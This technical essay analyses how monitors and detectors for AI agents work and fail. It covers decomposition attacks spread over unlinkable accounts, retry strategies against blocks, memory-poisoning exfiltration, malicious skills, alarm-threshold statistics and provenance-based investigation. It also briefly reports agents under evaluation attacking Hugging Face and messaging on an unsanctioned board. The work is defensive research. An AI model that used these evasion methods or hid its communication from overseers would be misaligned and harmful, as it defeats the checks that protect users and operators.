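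Azarafrooz's own results look like elicitation error. The full-log reader received every prompt in full but caught fewer rewritten attacks than the 50-entry memory. A program computed that memory from the same prompts, so by the data processing inequality, the memory held no more information about the attacker's goal than the full log did.

So the inequality can't rank real detectors. Checking prompts before the agent acts is still good advice, but because of the timing. The theorem doesn't support discarding the logs, since prompts and logs together never carry less information than prompts alone.

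### Two worlds with identical requests

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, an August 2026 paper whose lead author also led the work on TwinGate, proves a limit that better models can't remove. It depends on the difference between two ways of grouping requests:

- A **linkable group** is a set of requests that the service can connect, using accounts, timing, routing or other metadata.
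- An **access coalition** is a party that can put all the answers it receives in one place.

The service observes linkable groups, but the harm depends on access coalitions, and the two can differ. Someone with three accounts that the service can't connect forms one coalition but appears as three groups. When two strangers share an account, their two coalitions appear as one group.

Suppose a harmful task needs three answers, and three apparently unconnected accounts each ask for one. The accounts could belong to a single attacker who combines the answers on a private computer, or to three strangers who never meet. The wording, order, timing and account details are the same in both cases.

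The proof takes the requests one at a time. If the monitor makes any random choices, we fix them to be the same in both worlds. The monitor receives the same first request in both, so it makes the same decision. The history is then still the same when the second request arrives, so the second decision is the same too, and so is the third. No rule based on the request record can therefore distinguish the two worlds. If the monitor allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in the first world and nothing happens in the second.

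Analyzing the requests further doesn't help. Embeddings, suspicion scores, summaries, draft answers and the model's activations are all computed from the same requests, so they follow the same pattern in both worlds. The data processing inequality applies directly here. If the requests carry no information about who combines the answers, nothing computed from them can either.

The proof shows that such a pair of worlds can exist, but not that they are equally likely. If three new accounts ask for matching pieces within a minute of each other, a defender has good reason to be suspicious. The study calculates attack success rates under a stronger assumption, called role exchangeability, in which each request for a particular piece is equally likely to be the attacker's, given everything the monitor can observe.

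Under that assumption, security has a definite price. The monitor can spoil a task by blocking just one piece, and the cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest honest users want. Let D be the number of honest requests for the cheapest piece, added up over all tasks, and let B be the number of honest requests that the monitor blocks on average. With one attempt per piece and no pieces shared between tasks, the lowest possible attack success rate is

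max(0, 1 − B/D)

If there is one task and 20 honest users want its rarest piece, halving the attacker's chance of success means wrongly blocking ten of those users on average.

### Familiar accounts and repeated attempts

A monitor can block far fewer honest requests when it can recognise honest users. If a laboratory has asked for the same calculation from the same account every week, the monitor can allow its requests and block the first such request from an unknown account. On the study's data, an ideal monitor could stop every first attempt while blocking about 0.8% of honest requests for the same pieces, if those requests came from stable accounts. That share rose to 17.5% when every honest user used a new account, as the attacker did.

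Retries remove this advantage. After a block, the attacker can try another wording or another account, and learns what passes. The defender learns much less, because a block doesn't show whether the person behind the request was an attacker or an honest newcomer. If everyone can make up to R attempts, the lowest possible attack success rate becomes

max(0, 1 − β / (d · [R − (R − 1)β]))

Here β is the share of honest requests that the monitor may block, and d is the share it would have to block to stop every attack at the first attempt. With β = 1% and d = 0.8%, no attack succeeds if the attacker has only one attempt (R = 1). The attacker's success rate rises to about 37% with two attempts and 92% with 16.

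Part of that rise comes from how the formula counts harm to honest users. To stop someone who tries 16 times, the monitor has to block all 16 attempts, and an honest user who keeps trying uses up the allowance just as quickly. If we count that user once, and only when every attempt fails, the limit no longer depends on R. A real attacker who adapts still gains from each retry, because the next attempt can look different.

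A small calculation shows why a low block rate gives so little protection. Suppose an attacker needs four pieces, and the monitor blocks each request 1% of the time. The chance of getting all four is

0.99^4 ≈ 96.1%

With one retry for each piece, the attacker fails to get a piece only if the monitor blocks both attempts, which happens 0.01² = 0.01% of the time:

(1 − 0.01²)^4 ≈ 99.96%

This assumes that the blocks are independent, that the block rate stays at 1% after a block, and that the attacker can retry without penalty. It also assumes that the monitor can't distinguish the attacker's requests from honest ones, so its 1% limit on blocking honest requests applies to the attacker's as well. If the monitor always repeated its first decision about a piece, retrying wouldn't help, and success would stay at 96.1%. If it banned every account linked to a block, the attacker would need a new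 identity for each retry.

### The experiment

The researchers built 91 programming tasks with unauthorised purposes and ran them only in an isolated test environment. Two commercial models refused each task when asked directly. The tasks needed 365 separate pieces of code, and the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They used automatic tests to check that the answers did the same job.

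They then compared ten policies, ranging from no defence to a privileged policy with an exact list of which piece each request would supply. The ten included adapted versions of TwinGate, the clustering monitor and the sequential monitor. An acceptable policy could block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. For comparison, they added an idealised monitor given data on who receives the answers.

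| Policy, with one attempt per piece | Attack success | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best realistic monitor within both caps | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Exact list of pieces, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Idealised monitor that knows who receives the answers | 0% | 0% |

The exact list made the policy safe only with drawbacks that few services would accept. When the same policy kept a separate record for each linkable group, attackers who used a new account for every request always succeeded. On 11 task families not used to train the defences, attacks against the policies within both caps succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

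In an easier setting, two monitors held attack success on the first attempt to about 9% and 0%, which shows that the benchmark can detect a good defence. However, a single retry raised both figures to nearly 99%.

These results illustrate the theory more than they test it. The researchers repeatedly reassigned which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, so no monitor could identify it by its wording. Real attackers may word their requests less carefully. There may also be fewer honest requests for the same pieces, which makes defence easier. In a test on the unfamiliar tasks with one harmless request per attack request instead of about 12, the sequential monitor held attack success to 40% at the first attempt and 84% by the fifth.

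Four of the realistic monitors read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the harmless requests opened with background text longer than that, so these monitors seldom reached the actual question. When the researchers deleted the background text and scored the requests again, the monitors still couldn't reliably separate the attacker's original requests from harmless ones for the same piece. The main conclusion therefore holds, but the table isn't a sound basis for judging the original versions of these systems.

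### Evidence from outside the requests

A defender can get around the limit by learning something the requests don't contain, or by restricting what an attacker can do with the answers.

**Reliable identity** makes it harder for one person to pass as many. The model provider is best placed to require it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes asking some users for a physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and organisations for a registration number. Photocopies, digital IDs and student cards aren't accepted. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as during an appeal.

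ID checks exclude people who don't have an accepted document and reduce privacy for everyone who has to submit one. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a policy change due in July covered ID scans, selfies and facial geometry templates, but only for a small subset of users with flagged accounts. Users had already criticised Persona's data retention. Limiting the checks to flagged accounts protects most people's privacy, but it misses an attacker whose separate requests never look suspicious. Even checking every user wouldn't stop several verified people from sharing their answers.

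Weaker signals can work when an operation is large. In February 2026, Anthropic reported distillation campaigns involving about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, which it attributed to three Chinese AI companies. The evidence included metadata, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and reports from other companies. So identities that an attacker believes are separate may well be linkable. But one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Sharing such signals between companies also spreads data about those customers.

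**Scoped permission** limits a user or an agent to the data and tools that a particular job requires. The company running the agent or the operator of a tool can provide it. Cartagena and Teixeira tested rules that specified which roles could call which tools with which arguments. The rules reduced leaks of personal information in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often. These attempts are acceptable if the rules reliably block them, and a monitor can investigate the denied calls. The main drawback is that honest users have to wait for approval when their work changes. Users may also have to disclose their role or the purpose of a request, but this loss of privacy is usually a smaller problem.

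Execution records can show where the answers went. If code from two unconnected accounts ends up in the same repository, or two agents upload files to the same server, the defender has evidence of pooling that the requests did not contain. The company running the agent and the operators of its tools hold these records. They are most useful when the attacker has to act inside the defender's systems, as in the DevOps case. If the attacker assembles the answers on a private computer, the defender has no record of it. Collecting these records barely restricts users' access, but it exposes employees' files, commands and connections to anyone who can read the logs.

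**Control over how outputs are used** prevents attackers from combining answers elsewhere. A provider could run the code it generates in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited connections, and return only the result, so the attacker would never have the pieces of code. Honest programmers could no longer inspect, adapt or keep their own code, and they would have to send their data to the provider's machines, where the provider could observe more of their work. The method also fails when the useful answer is text, which anyone can read and copy.

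## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the detector

Most detectors produce a score, and the defender chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. The defender can't choose a threshold from the detector's recall and false positive rate alone, because the share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are, and on most services they are very rare.

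### From recall to precision

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. In N sessions, the detector raises about N · π · r true alarms and N · (1 − π) · f false ones. Precision is the true share:

precision = π · r / (π · r + (1 − π) · f)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm during an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm. People often consider only f and ignore π, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

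*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the rule to computer security. Its example is a small site that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so π is 0.00002. Even a detector that catches every intrusion must have a false positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Recall affects precision much less, since cutting recall from 100% to 70% at the stricter rate lowers precision only from about 66% to 58%.

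Axelsson assumed these frequencies, but later researchers ran into the same problem in practice. *Living-off-the-land* attacks misuse programs that come with the operating system, so they look like ordinary administration. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports far more false positives than the researchers had expected, and they later traced the excess to the base rate.

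### One million sessions and 100 attacks

Suppose a service handles a million sessions a month, of which 100 are attacks, and a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm. The recall and false positive rates below are invented, but as is usual, a higher threshold lowers both.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
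| Very low | 95% | 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% | 4,174 |
| Low | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.89% | 841 |
| High | 75% | 0.1% | 75 | 1,000 | 7.0% | 90 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% | 13 |

Comparing neighbouring rows shows how many hours of review each extra detected attack requires. Moving from the very high threshold to the high one catches 25 more attacks for 77 more hours, or about three hours each. The next step down takes 50 hours per extra attack, and the last takes 667. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a measure that adds the cost of running a detector to the damage from the attacks it misses. If a missed attack does as much damage as 100 hours of review would cost, the low threshold is the best of the four.

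The right threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. At the low threshold, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, but an attack is about 89 times as likely after an alarm as before it. That could justify holding an upload until someone approves it, but not closing the customer's account. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond.

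Reviewers may also stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators lose faith in a system well before half its alarms are false. All four thresholds in the table produce a higher share of false alarms than that. But some false alarms are avoidable. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that false positives deserve the same close analysis as true positives. If a single nightly script causes a third of the false alarms, one narrow exception could remove that third.

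The defender rarely knows the base rate of attacks, π. At one attack per 10,000 sessions, someone would have to review about 30,000 randomly chosen sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Estimating either the base rate or the number of missed attacks from random checks therefore takes a lot of reviewing. Staged attacks can measure recall, but only for the kinds of attack that the testers think of.

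### A detector that caught nearly everything

In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) tested a detector for attacks through an agent's memory. The attacker hides a rule in a document, telling the agent to send certain emails to an outside address. The agent saves the rule to memory, then retrieves it in a later session and sends the email. The detector reads the names, order and number of tool calls, but not their contents or the email recipients.

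Whether the detector can find the retrieval depends on how the application supplies memory. If the agent calls a memory tool, the log records the call. But some applications search the memory themselves and add the result to the context window without a tool call. When Leong removed the memory tools and had the application supply the planted rule, attacks succeeded in 33 of 40 trials with GPT-4.1 and 20 of 40 with GPT-4o. The tool log contained no memory retrieval, so even a better classifier could not have found one. The operator can fix this by logging the application's own memory reads, which OpenTelemetry's conventions allow.

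When a logged tool was the only source of the attacker's address, the agent had to retrieve the address before sending anything to it. Leong found no exception in 289 eligible successful attacks. These attacks covered four models, exact and similarity-based memory searches, and two ways of sending data out (email and document sharing).

Harmless agents also look things up before sending email. Leong ran 4,160 harmless sessions on 13 models. In these sessions, agents could use stored facts, such as deadlines, to write to their team. The detector flagged every session in which the agent retrieved something from memory before sending an email, and no others. These made up 24.7% of sessions (514 of 2,080) when looking up the facts was optional and 57.6% (1,199 of 2,080) when it was mandatory.

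With a recall of 98% and the lower false positive rate, precision at a base rate of 1% is

0.01 × 0.98 / (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.247) ≈ 3.85%

A precision of 3.85% means that one alarm in 26 is a real attack. This is the best case at this base rate, and the higher false positive rate lowers precision to 1.69%. With 100 attacks in a million sessions, precision would be about 0.04% at most. The recall figure comes from different tests and partly different models, but even perfect recall would raise precision only from 3.85% to 3.93%.

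False positives also varied by model and memory tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models usually checked memory before writing, so the detector flagged 76% to 100% of their harmless sessions. It flagged none of GPT-4.1's. But when GPT-4.1 had a search tool instead of one that needed an exact name, it searched before emailing in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. A company could therefore cause many false alarms by changing only the memory tool.

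### Why a necessary step is not evidence of malice

Bayes' rule can also be written in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(step | attack) / P(step | harmless session)

If an attack can't succeed without a step, the top of the fraction is 1 for successful attacks, and the bottom depends on how often honest users take the same step. The step is therefore weak evidence of an attack when most honest users also take it. In Leong's harmless sessions, the fraction was about 4 when retrieval was optional and 1.7 when it was mandatory.

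The step was also a poor guide to whether an attack had succeeded. In a test of seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini retrieved the planted rule and then sent or drafted an email in all 20 of their trials, but never addressed one to the attacker. Across the seven models, the correlation between the rate of this pattern and the attack success rate was only 0.03.

A missing step can rule out an attack. If the agent can get the attacker's address only through a logged tool, and a complete log shows no retrieval, this attack did not happen. The defender has to be sure that the log is complete and that the agent could not have learned the address elsewhere.

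An earlier version of the paper recommended using the pattern as a first filter, followed by a check for outside recipients. That combination had looked perfect because all the harmless emails tested at that point went to colleagues. Leong then tested 129 legitimate emails to clients, suppliers and auditors. The recipient check necessarily flagged all 129, and the combined check flagged 58, or 45%. Leong withdrew the recommendation. A check of the email's content or purpose might work better, but the study did not test one.

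### What 289 attacks without an exception can prove

When an event never occurs in n independent trials, a standard upper limit on its true rate is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

The limit is the upper end of the Wilson interval, a range for a proportion that works fairly well with small samples. For n = 289, the limit is 1.3%, which looks like a strong guarantee.

But many of the 289 attacks repeated the same scenario with the same model. The agent nearly always behaved the same way within a scenario, so a repeat added little information. The attacks came from only 87 distinct scenarios, spread over eight experimental groups. To account for this clustering, Leong's more cautious calculation uses the number of scenarios in each group for n.

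Leong had set a target in advance of an upper limit of 10% or less within a group. Meeting it takes at least 35 scenarios, but the largest group had 33, which gave a limit of 10.4%. Counting that group's 62 successful attacks separately would have lowered the limit to 5.8% and met the target. Combining two groups after the fact gave 35 scenarios and a limit of 9.9%, but Leong did not count this as meeting the target.

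The pattern is convincing because an agent can't use an address it has no other way to obtain, but the data alone provide a weaker guarantee than 289 successes suggest. Testing more scenarios would have strengthened that guarantee far more than repeating the same ones.

### Small errors over many steps

Some monitors judge every step, while their reports describe errors per step. If each harmless step has a 0.5% chance of causing a false alarm, a session of 50 independent steps has a

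1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%

chance of at least one. In a service with a million such sessions, about 222,000 would be interrupted. To keep the rate per session at 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.02%.

Steps in a real session are not independent. If a project's file names trigger false alarms, a monitor may raise ten in one session and none in the next nine. The share of sessions with an alarm can range from 0.5%, if every step in a session gets the same verdict, to 25%, if no session has more than one alarm. A team should therefore measure false alarms over whole sessions of realistic length instead of calculating them from single steps.

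The chance of detecting an attack also grows with each step. A monitor with an independent 20% chance of flagging each step of a five-step attack catches 67% of attacks at some point. If the fifth step does the damage and the monitor flags it only afterwards, the monitor catches 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%, of attacks in time.

### Two-stage review

A cheap first monitor can examine everything and pass suspicious sessions to a slower, more accurate one. Only sessions that both monitors flag go to a person. The combined false positive rate is

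P(first flags | harmless) × P(second flags | harmless and first flagged)

A first-stage monitor set to the very low threshold in the earlier table passes on 95 attacks and 49,995 harmless sessions. If the second monitor confirms 90% of those attacks and 2% of those harmless sessions, reviewers receive about 86 attacks and 1,000 false alarms, which take 90 hours to review. The single monitor with the high threshold caught only 75 attacks for the same 90 hours of review.

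This depends on the second monitor correcting the first one's mistakes. If both react to the word "password", the second might flag half the harmless sessions it receives, even if it would flag only 2% of ordinary traffic. Reviewers would then face about 25,000 false alarms and 2,090 hours of work, and precision would fall from 7.9% to 0.34%. The second monitor also cannot recover the five attacks that the first did not pass on.

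Leong's recipient check had this problem, as it removed none of the memory pattern's false alarms on legitimate emails to outside partners. Brown and colleagues used the same small model and safety prompt for both stages of their clustering monitor. The second stage had extra evidence from other sessions, but both stages could still share a tendency to mistake defensive security work for an attack.

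Using a different model for the second stage may help it avoid repeating the first stage's errors, but using different evidence, such as permission records or the destination of the data, is more reliable. The second stage's false positive rate should be measured on harmless sessions that the first stage flagged, since those are the ones it will receive.

### How guardrails judge records of tool use

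A guard model that resists jailbreaks may still be poor at reading an agent's tool calls. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceSafe-Bench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 multi-step records of tool use. It covers 12 categories of risk, including prompt injection, privacy leaks, invented information and mismatched tool interfaces. The researchers tested 13 general language models acting as guards and seven specialised guardrails.

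Performance had a correlation of 0.79 with scores on tests of structured data such as JSON, a common format for tool calls, but almost no correlation with resistance to standard jailbreaks. The general models consistently beat the specialised guardrails, and a model's architecture mattered more than its size. A team choosing a guard for an agent should therefore test it on that agent's tool records instead of relying on its jailbreak scores.

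The correlation may partly reflect the benchmark's contents. Some of its categories are interface errors, which a guard can detect by checking formats, without inferring an attacker's plan. The sample of guards is also small. If the 0.79 correlation was calculated across all 20 guards, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.53 to 0.91.

Accuracy held up in longer records and improved at later steps, where the guards could judge what the agent had done instead of just reading tool descriptions. In the earlier test, monitors lost track of violations in very long records, but those records were padded with irrelevant searches. Later steps are easier to judge when they add evidence, though by then the harm may already have happened.

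### A test procedure

A team can test a detector in seven steps:

1. **Define the violation.** The team writes down what the agent may do, what breaks the rules and which event completes the harm. *TRACE* (2026) describes a record that its guard wrongly passed as safe. A user asked for a faster assembly line, and the agent raised the speed setting from 5 to 8. The tool calls looked legitimate, and the danger lay in the physical machinery. Testers can label such cases consistently only if the policy includes the machine's safe limits.

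2. **Include hard benign cases.** Leong's harmless emails to clients exposed a fault that internal emails had hidden. The team should report hard cases separately, because mixing them with easy ones lets the proportions of the mix determine the result. It also needs a random sample of ordinary traffic to predict the number of alarms.

3. **Split the data by scenario.** All versions of a scenario belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. Leong's classifier scored an AUC of 0.99 with a random split, but its 2,520 sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of features. A simple table that memorised the usual label for each combination did equally well. When Leong kept each combination entirely out of training before testing on it, accuracy fell to 76%, which is what always guessing "attack" would achieve.

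4. **Measure detection before harm.** A correct verdict on a finished record doesn't show that the detector could have stopped the attack. *ATBench* (2026) labels whole records and has no labels for single steps, so it can't measure this. *StepGuard* (2026) uses it to test verdicts on completed records. For detection in advance, Mou, Xue and colleagues, in *ToolSafe*, built a benchmark of individual tool calls and a guard that checks each call before it runs.

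5. **Let testers adapt.** Testers should be able to revise failed attacks, as real attackers do, and the report should state how many attempts they had and what they could see. After the team fixes the weaknesses, it needs new attacks for the final test, since the old ones shaped the fixes.

6. **Remove log sources on purpose.** The team reruns the test without memory reads, then without network records, and so on. It should also rename a tool. When Leong's memory tool had an unfamiliar name, the trained classifier caught none of 38 successful attacks on GPT-4.1. After Leong mapped the new name to the old one, it caught 33. A detector should report that data are missing, because an operator could otherwise mistake its silence for safety.

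7. **Report uncertainty.** Every rate needs the number of cases behind it and an interval. Repeated runs of one scenario should not count as separate scenarios.

### How wide the interval can be

In the rewritten attacks of the cross-session benchmark, Azarafrooz's 50-entry memory caught 19 of 26, or 73%. For an observed share p in n cases, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

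The detector caught 19 of 26 attack scenarios, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its detection rate of roughly 54% to 86%. It could therefore be missing nearly half of attacks or only about one in seven. The interval also assumes that the 26 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter, but Azarafrooz chose one for each type. It doesn't account for new kinds of attack.

The 73% figure is also a weak measure of early detection, because the benchmark marks the step that completes the harm in only six of the 26 attack types. For the other 20, it counts detection at any time.

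Showing that a false positive rate is very low requires a large test. The memory reader raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary harmless cases, but by the formula for zero events, its true rate could be as high as 22%. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,840 independent harmless sessions with no false alarms, and to show that it is below 0.01%, about 38,400. Few agent benchmarks are close to that size, but a company can often draw enough sessions from its own traffic if it can confirm that they are harmless.

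### Campaigns and conversations

Bayes' rule gives the correct precision only if recall, the false positive rate and the base rate all use the same unit. Brown and colleagues measure recall per campaign, counting a campaign as caught if it triggers at least one refusal, but they measure false positives per conversation. Each measure is reasonable alone, but combining them in the formula gives the wrong precision.

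Suppose a million conversations include 100 attack campaigns of five conversations each, or 500 attack conversations in total. As in one published setting, the monitor catches 65.8% of campaigns and interrupts 1.47% of harmless conversations. Someone who treats the 65.8% as recall per conversation would expect 329 true alarms and a precision of 2.2%.

If the monitor has the same independent chance q of flagging each conversation in a campaign, then

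1 − (1 − q)^5 = 0.658, so q ≈ 19%

That means about 97 of nearly 14,800 alarms are true, a precision of 0.65%. The mixed calculation overstated the monitor's precision by a factor of more than three.

The best unit for counting detections and false alarms is whatever a reviewer opens as one case. If reviewers examine accounts, the team should count attacking accounts caught and honest accounts flagged. The share of honest accounts flagged can be much higher than the false-alarm rate per conversation. At a rate of 1.47% per conversation, an honest account with 20 independent conversations has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

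## Reconstructing an attack from records that can be trusted

Suppose a reviewer agrees that the upload in Friday's alarm about the DevOps agent looks wrong. The company now has to find out what data left, how it got out, who asked for it and what else is affected. Unlike the detector, an investigator can use all the records, including those from after the alarm.

### The order of work

1. **Preserve the records.** The investigator copies the logs, the agent's memory, the summary file and the version of db.conf that the agent read. Automatic deletion has to stop, and the investigator notes how far each machine's clock is off.
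2. **Find the entry point.** This is the event where the problem first shows, which is often late in the attack. Here it is the upload.
3. **Trace backward to sources.** The joined records lead from the upload back through summary.md and memory note m8 to db.conf. A search by user identifier adds sessions one and two, which are not on this path.
4. **Trace forward to effects.** Another session may have loaded note m8, a colleague may have copied the summary from the shared folder, and someone may have used the password to log in to the database.
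5. **Judge authority and harm.** Every permission check passed, so the investigator compares the upload with the agent's written procedures. The outside service's download log and the database's login records help show whether anyone obtained and used the password.
6. **Contain the attack.** The company suspends the user's account, blocks the address, and removes the note and the summary.

The company should change the database password as soon as it suspects a leak, because this destroys no evidence. Clearing the agent's memory has to wait until the memory has been copied, because it would destroy note m8, the link between sessions three and four. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, recommends a tested procedure for halting an agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued actions. Cancelling queued actions is easy to forget,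 but a scheduled upload can run after the agent has stopped.

### A graph of what the agent had and what it did

Steps two to five are easier if the records already form a provenance graph, which links each action to the data, instructions and permissions from which it arose. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, a paper from May, propose one called Agent-BOM. The name comes from the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components. They write the graph as

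B = (A, V, E, α)

where A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the directed links between nodes, and α the security attributes attached to them, such as a text's source or whether a user confirmed an action. The nodes belong to two layers.

| Layer | Kinds of node | In the DevOps attack |
|---|---|---|
| Static: what the agent has | Models, prompts, tools, skills, code, long-term memory | The file reader, the web request tool, note m8 |
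| Runtime: what happens during a task | Outside inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions, observations | The user's requests, the context window, the decision to post, the upload |

Links between the layers show, for example, that an action used a tool or that a context window included a memory entry. They also connect sessions, because two context windows can link to the same memory entry.

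An auditing rule has four parts, which match the middle four steps of the investigation:

R = ⟨v_entry, P_back, P_fwd, C⟩

The program finds a suspicious node or link (v_entry), follows links back to its origin (P_back) and forward to its effects (P_fwd), and checks whether the whole path meets the conditions C. For the DevOps agent, the entry is the upload, the backward path ends at db.conf, and the forward path ends with the outside server's confirmation. The conditions could be that the data carries the label "secret", the destination is outside the company, and nobody recorded an approval.

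An analyst would have to write that rule. Li and colleagues supply ten, one for each of OWASP's main risks for agents, but most check for an untrusted source. The tool misuse rule, for example, applies only if untrusted context or abnormal feedback influenced the call. In the DevOps case, the data came from the company's own file and the instructions came from a logged-in user. The rule for exploited trust does cover manipulative users, but the investigator would first have to show that this user was manipulative.

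The graph also includes the agent's written reasoning as a step on the path. Because that reasoning may not be what caused an action, a path that depends on it is weaker evidence than one that follows a file from one tool to another.

### Four attacks on OpenClaw

Li and colleagues built Agent-BOM as a plug-in for OpenClaw, an agent program that can use files, memory, tools and email, with GPT-5 as the model. The plug-in collects the static layer from code and settings and most of the runtime layer from logs. It also needs recording points inside OpenClaw to capture how the program assembles each prompt.

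They tested it on four composite scenarios, based on attacks from earlier research:

- An attacker disguises a deletion command as a maintenance rule, and the agent saves it to memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves the command and deletes its own workspace.
- A third-party skill that is supposed to report the weather reads a sensitive configuration file and sends it out. The researchers also altered the agent's memory so that the skill would run at the start of each session.
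- Someone tampers with a message from a planning agent to one of two worker agents. The worker takes on the wrong role and passes the mistake to the other worker.
- An agent with a malicious system prompt tells a second agent to send emails without asking the user. The second agent saves this as a user preference and later acts on it.

Agent-BOM recovered the attack path in all four scenarios, which together covered all ten rules. Its graph can therefore represent attacks that last across sessions or pass through several agents, which is a reasonable first test of a format.

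The study provides little evidence of accuracy, although the researchers claim in the abstract that Agent-BOM "can accurately reconstruct" such attacks. They chose the attacks, wrote the rules and knew the answers. They report no harmless runs, so there is no false positive rate, and no comparison with an analyst who used ordinary logs. Even if the four cases were a random sample of real attacks, the earlier formula for events that never occurred shows that four successes out of four would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 49%.

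### A language model that investigates system logs

Many companies will have no recording points inside their agents, but their servers can record processes, files and connections. The difficulty there is volume. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, a paper from September, describe ANCHOR, which filters these records and has a language model investigate what remains. It works in five steps:

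1. It divides the records into 15-minute windows. A network trained on harmless days guesses the type of each interaction, such as a read or an execution, from the process and the file or address involved. A large error means that the interaction is unusual for this system.
2. It sets a separate threshold for each type r in each window W: τ(W, r) = μ(W, r) + k · σ(W, r). Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, and k comes from harmless data.
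3. It links windows that share a rare combination of an object, an action and a role, such as a web server starting a program. A combination found in df of N harmless windows has the rarity log(N/df). Linked windows form a queue, which also includes quiet windows in short gaps.
4. A language model examines the queue one process at a time. It receives examples of normal behaviour on this system and a list of risky kinds of file access, and labels the activity likely benign, suspicious or highly suspicious. For a suspicious case, ANCHOR looks up every object involved. If one has no record of normal use, the label rises to highly suspicious. Otherwise, the model judges again with the extra information.
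5. Only highly suspicious findings enter a case file, which the model reads when it examines later windows.

The separate thresholds matter because errors differ greatly by event type. On one dataset, the median error was about 0.08 for file reads and 6.48 for receiving network data. When the researchers used one threshold for all types and a less specific measure of rarity, the number of harmless windows flagged rose from 0 to 124 out of 177.

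The case file makes ANCHOR stateful. Keeping doubtful findings out of it prevents an early guess from influencing everything that follows, but also prevents several weak clues from being combined into stronger evidence. A wrong finding made with high confidence enters the file and stays there. New, legitimate software is a likely source of such mistakes because it has no record of normal use.

The test data came from exercises that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran in 2018 and 2019, in which experts attacked computers that were also doing ordinary work. For each attack, the researchers counted how many known traces, such as malicious files and addresses, ANCHOR recovered and how many it assigned to the right stage. They compared ANCHOR with OCR-APT, an earlier system whose language model has neither a baseline of normal behaviour nor a case file. Both systems used DeepSeek V4 Flash.

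| Data | Traces found: ANCHOR | Traces found: OCR-APT | Right stage: ANCHOR | Right stage: OCR-APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, 2018 | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Linux, 2018 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The lead in traces found was smaller when both systems used GPT-4o-mini, at 14 to 11 on FreeBSD and 6 to 5 on Linux. On two Android datasets, ANCHOR found only 3 of 14 and 7 of 18. Small differences mean little with so few traces, but ANCHOR's stage scores were also low. On the FreeBSD data, it found most of the traces but assigned more than half of those to the wrong stage, so an analyst would still have to work out how the attack developed.

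Much of the improvement came from knowing what is normal. OCR-APT's published reports described routine FreeBSD monitoring tools as attacker reconnaissance. On the same data, ANCHOR found 7 of 16 traces using only its filtered evidence, and adding the record of normal interactions produced the largest single gain.

Investigating a full day of records with ANCHOR cost $0.67 on the FreeBSD data (about 4.5 million input tokens) and $1.31 on the Linux data (about 8.8 million). OCR-APT cost less than a cent. ANCHOR still costs far less than an analyst's wages, but its figures exclude the filtering server and the work of collecting clean training data.

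ANCHOR would probably miss the DevOps attack, because reading settings, writing a summary and contacting an outside service are all normal for that agent, and the system records don't contain the user's requests. ANCHOR would be more useful if the thief later used the stolen password to break into the database server and did something unusual there. Links between windows can also break when names change. On the Linux data, ANCHOR missed three of ten attack windows, two of them because the attacker had moved to differently named files and programs.

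### How records become unreliable

Both systems depend on intact logs. Agent-BOM's design assumes that nobody can tamper with its recording component, and ANCHOR's assumes the same of the operating system. In practice, logs can be unreliable in several ways.

Events can be missing because a recorder was switched off, overloaded or not connected to the right place. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that research has studied how to make logs unchangeable, and examines instead whether they stay complete under real load. Agents can also use channels that nobody planned to record. Goli cites an investigation of July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under evaluation. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. A log limited to approved channels between agents would not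 have included these exchanges.

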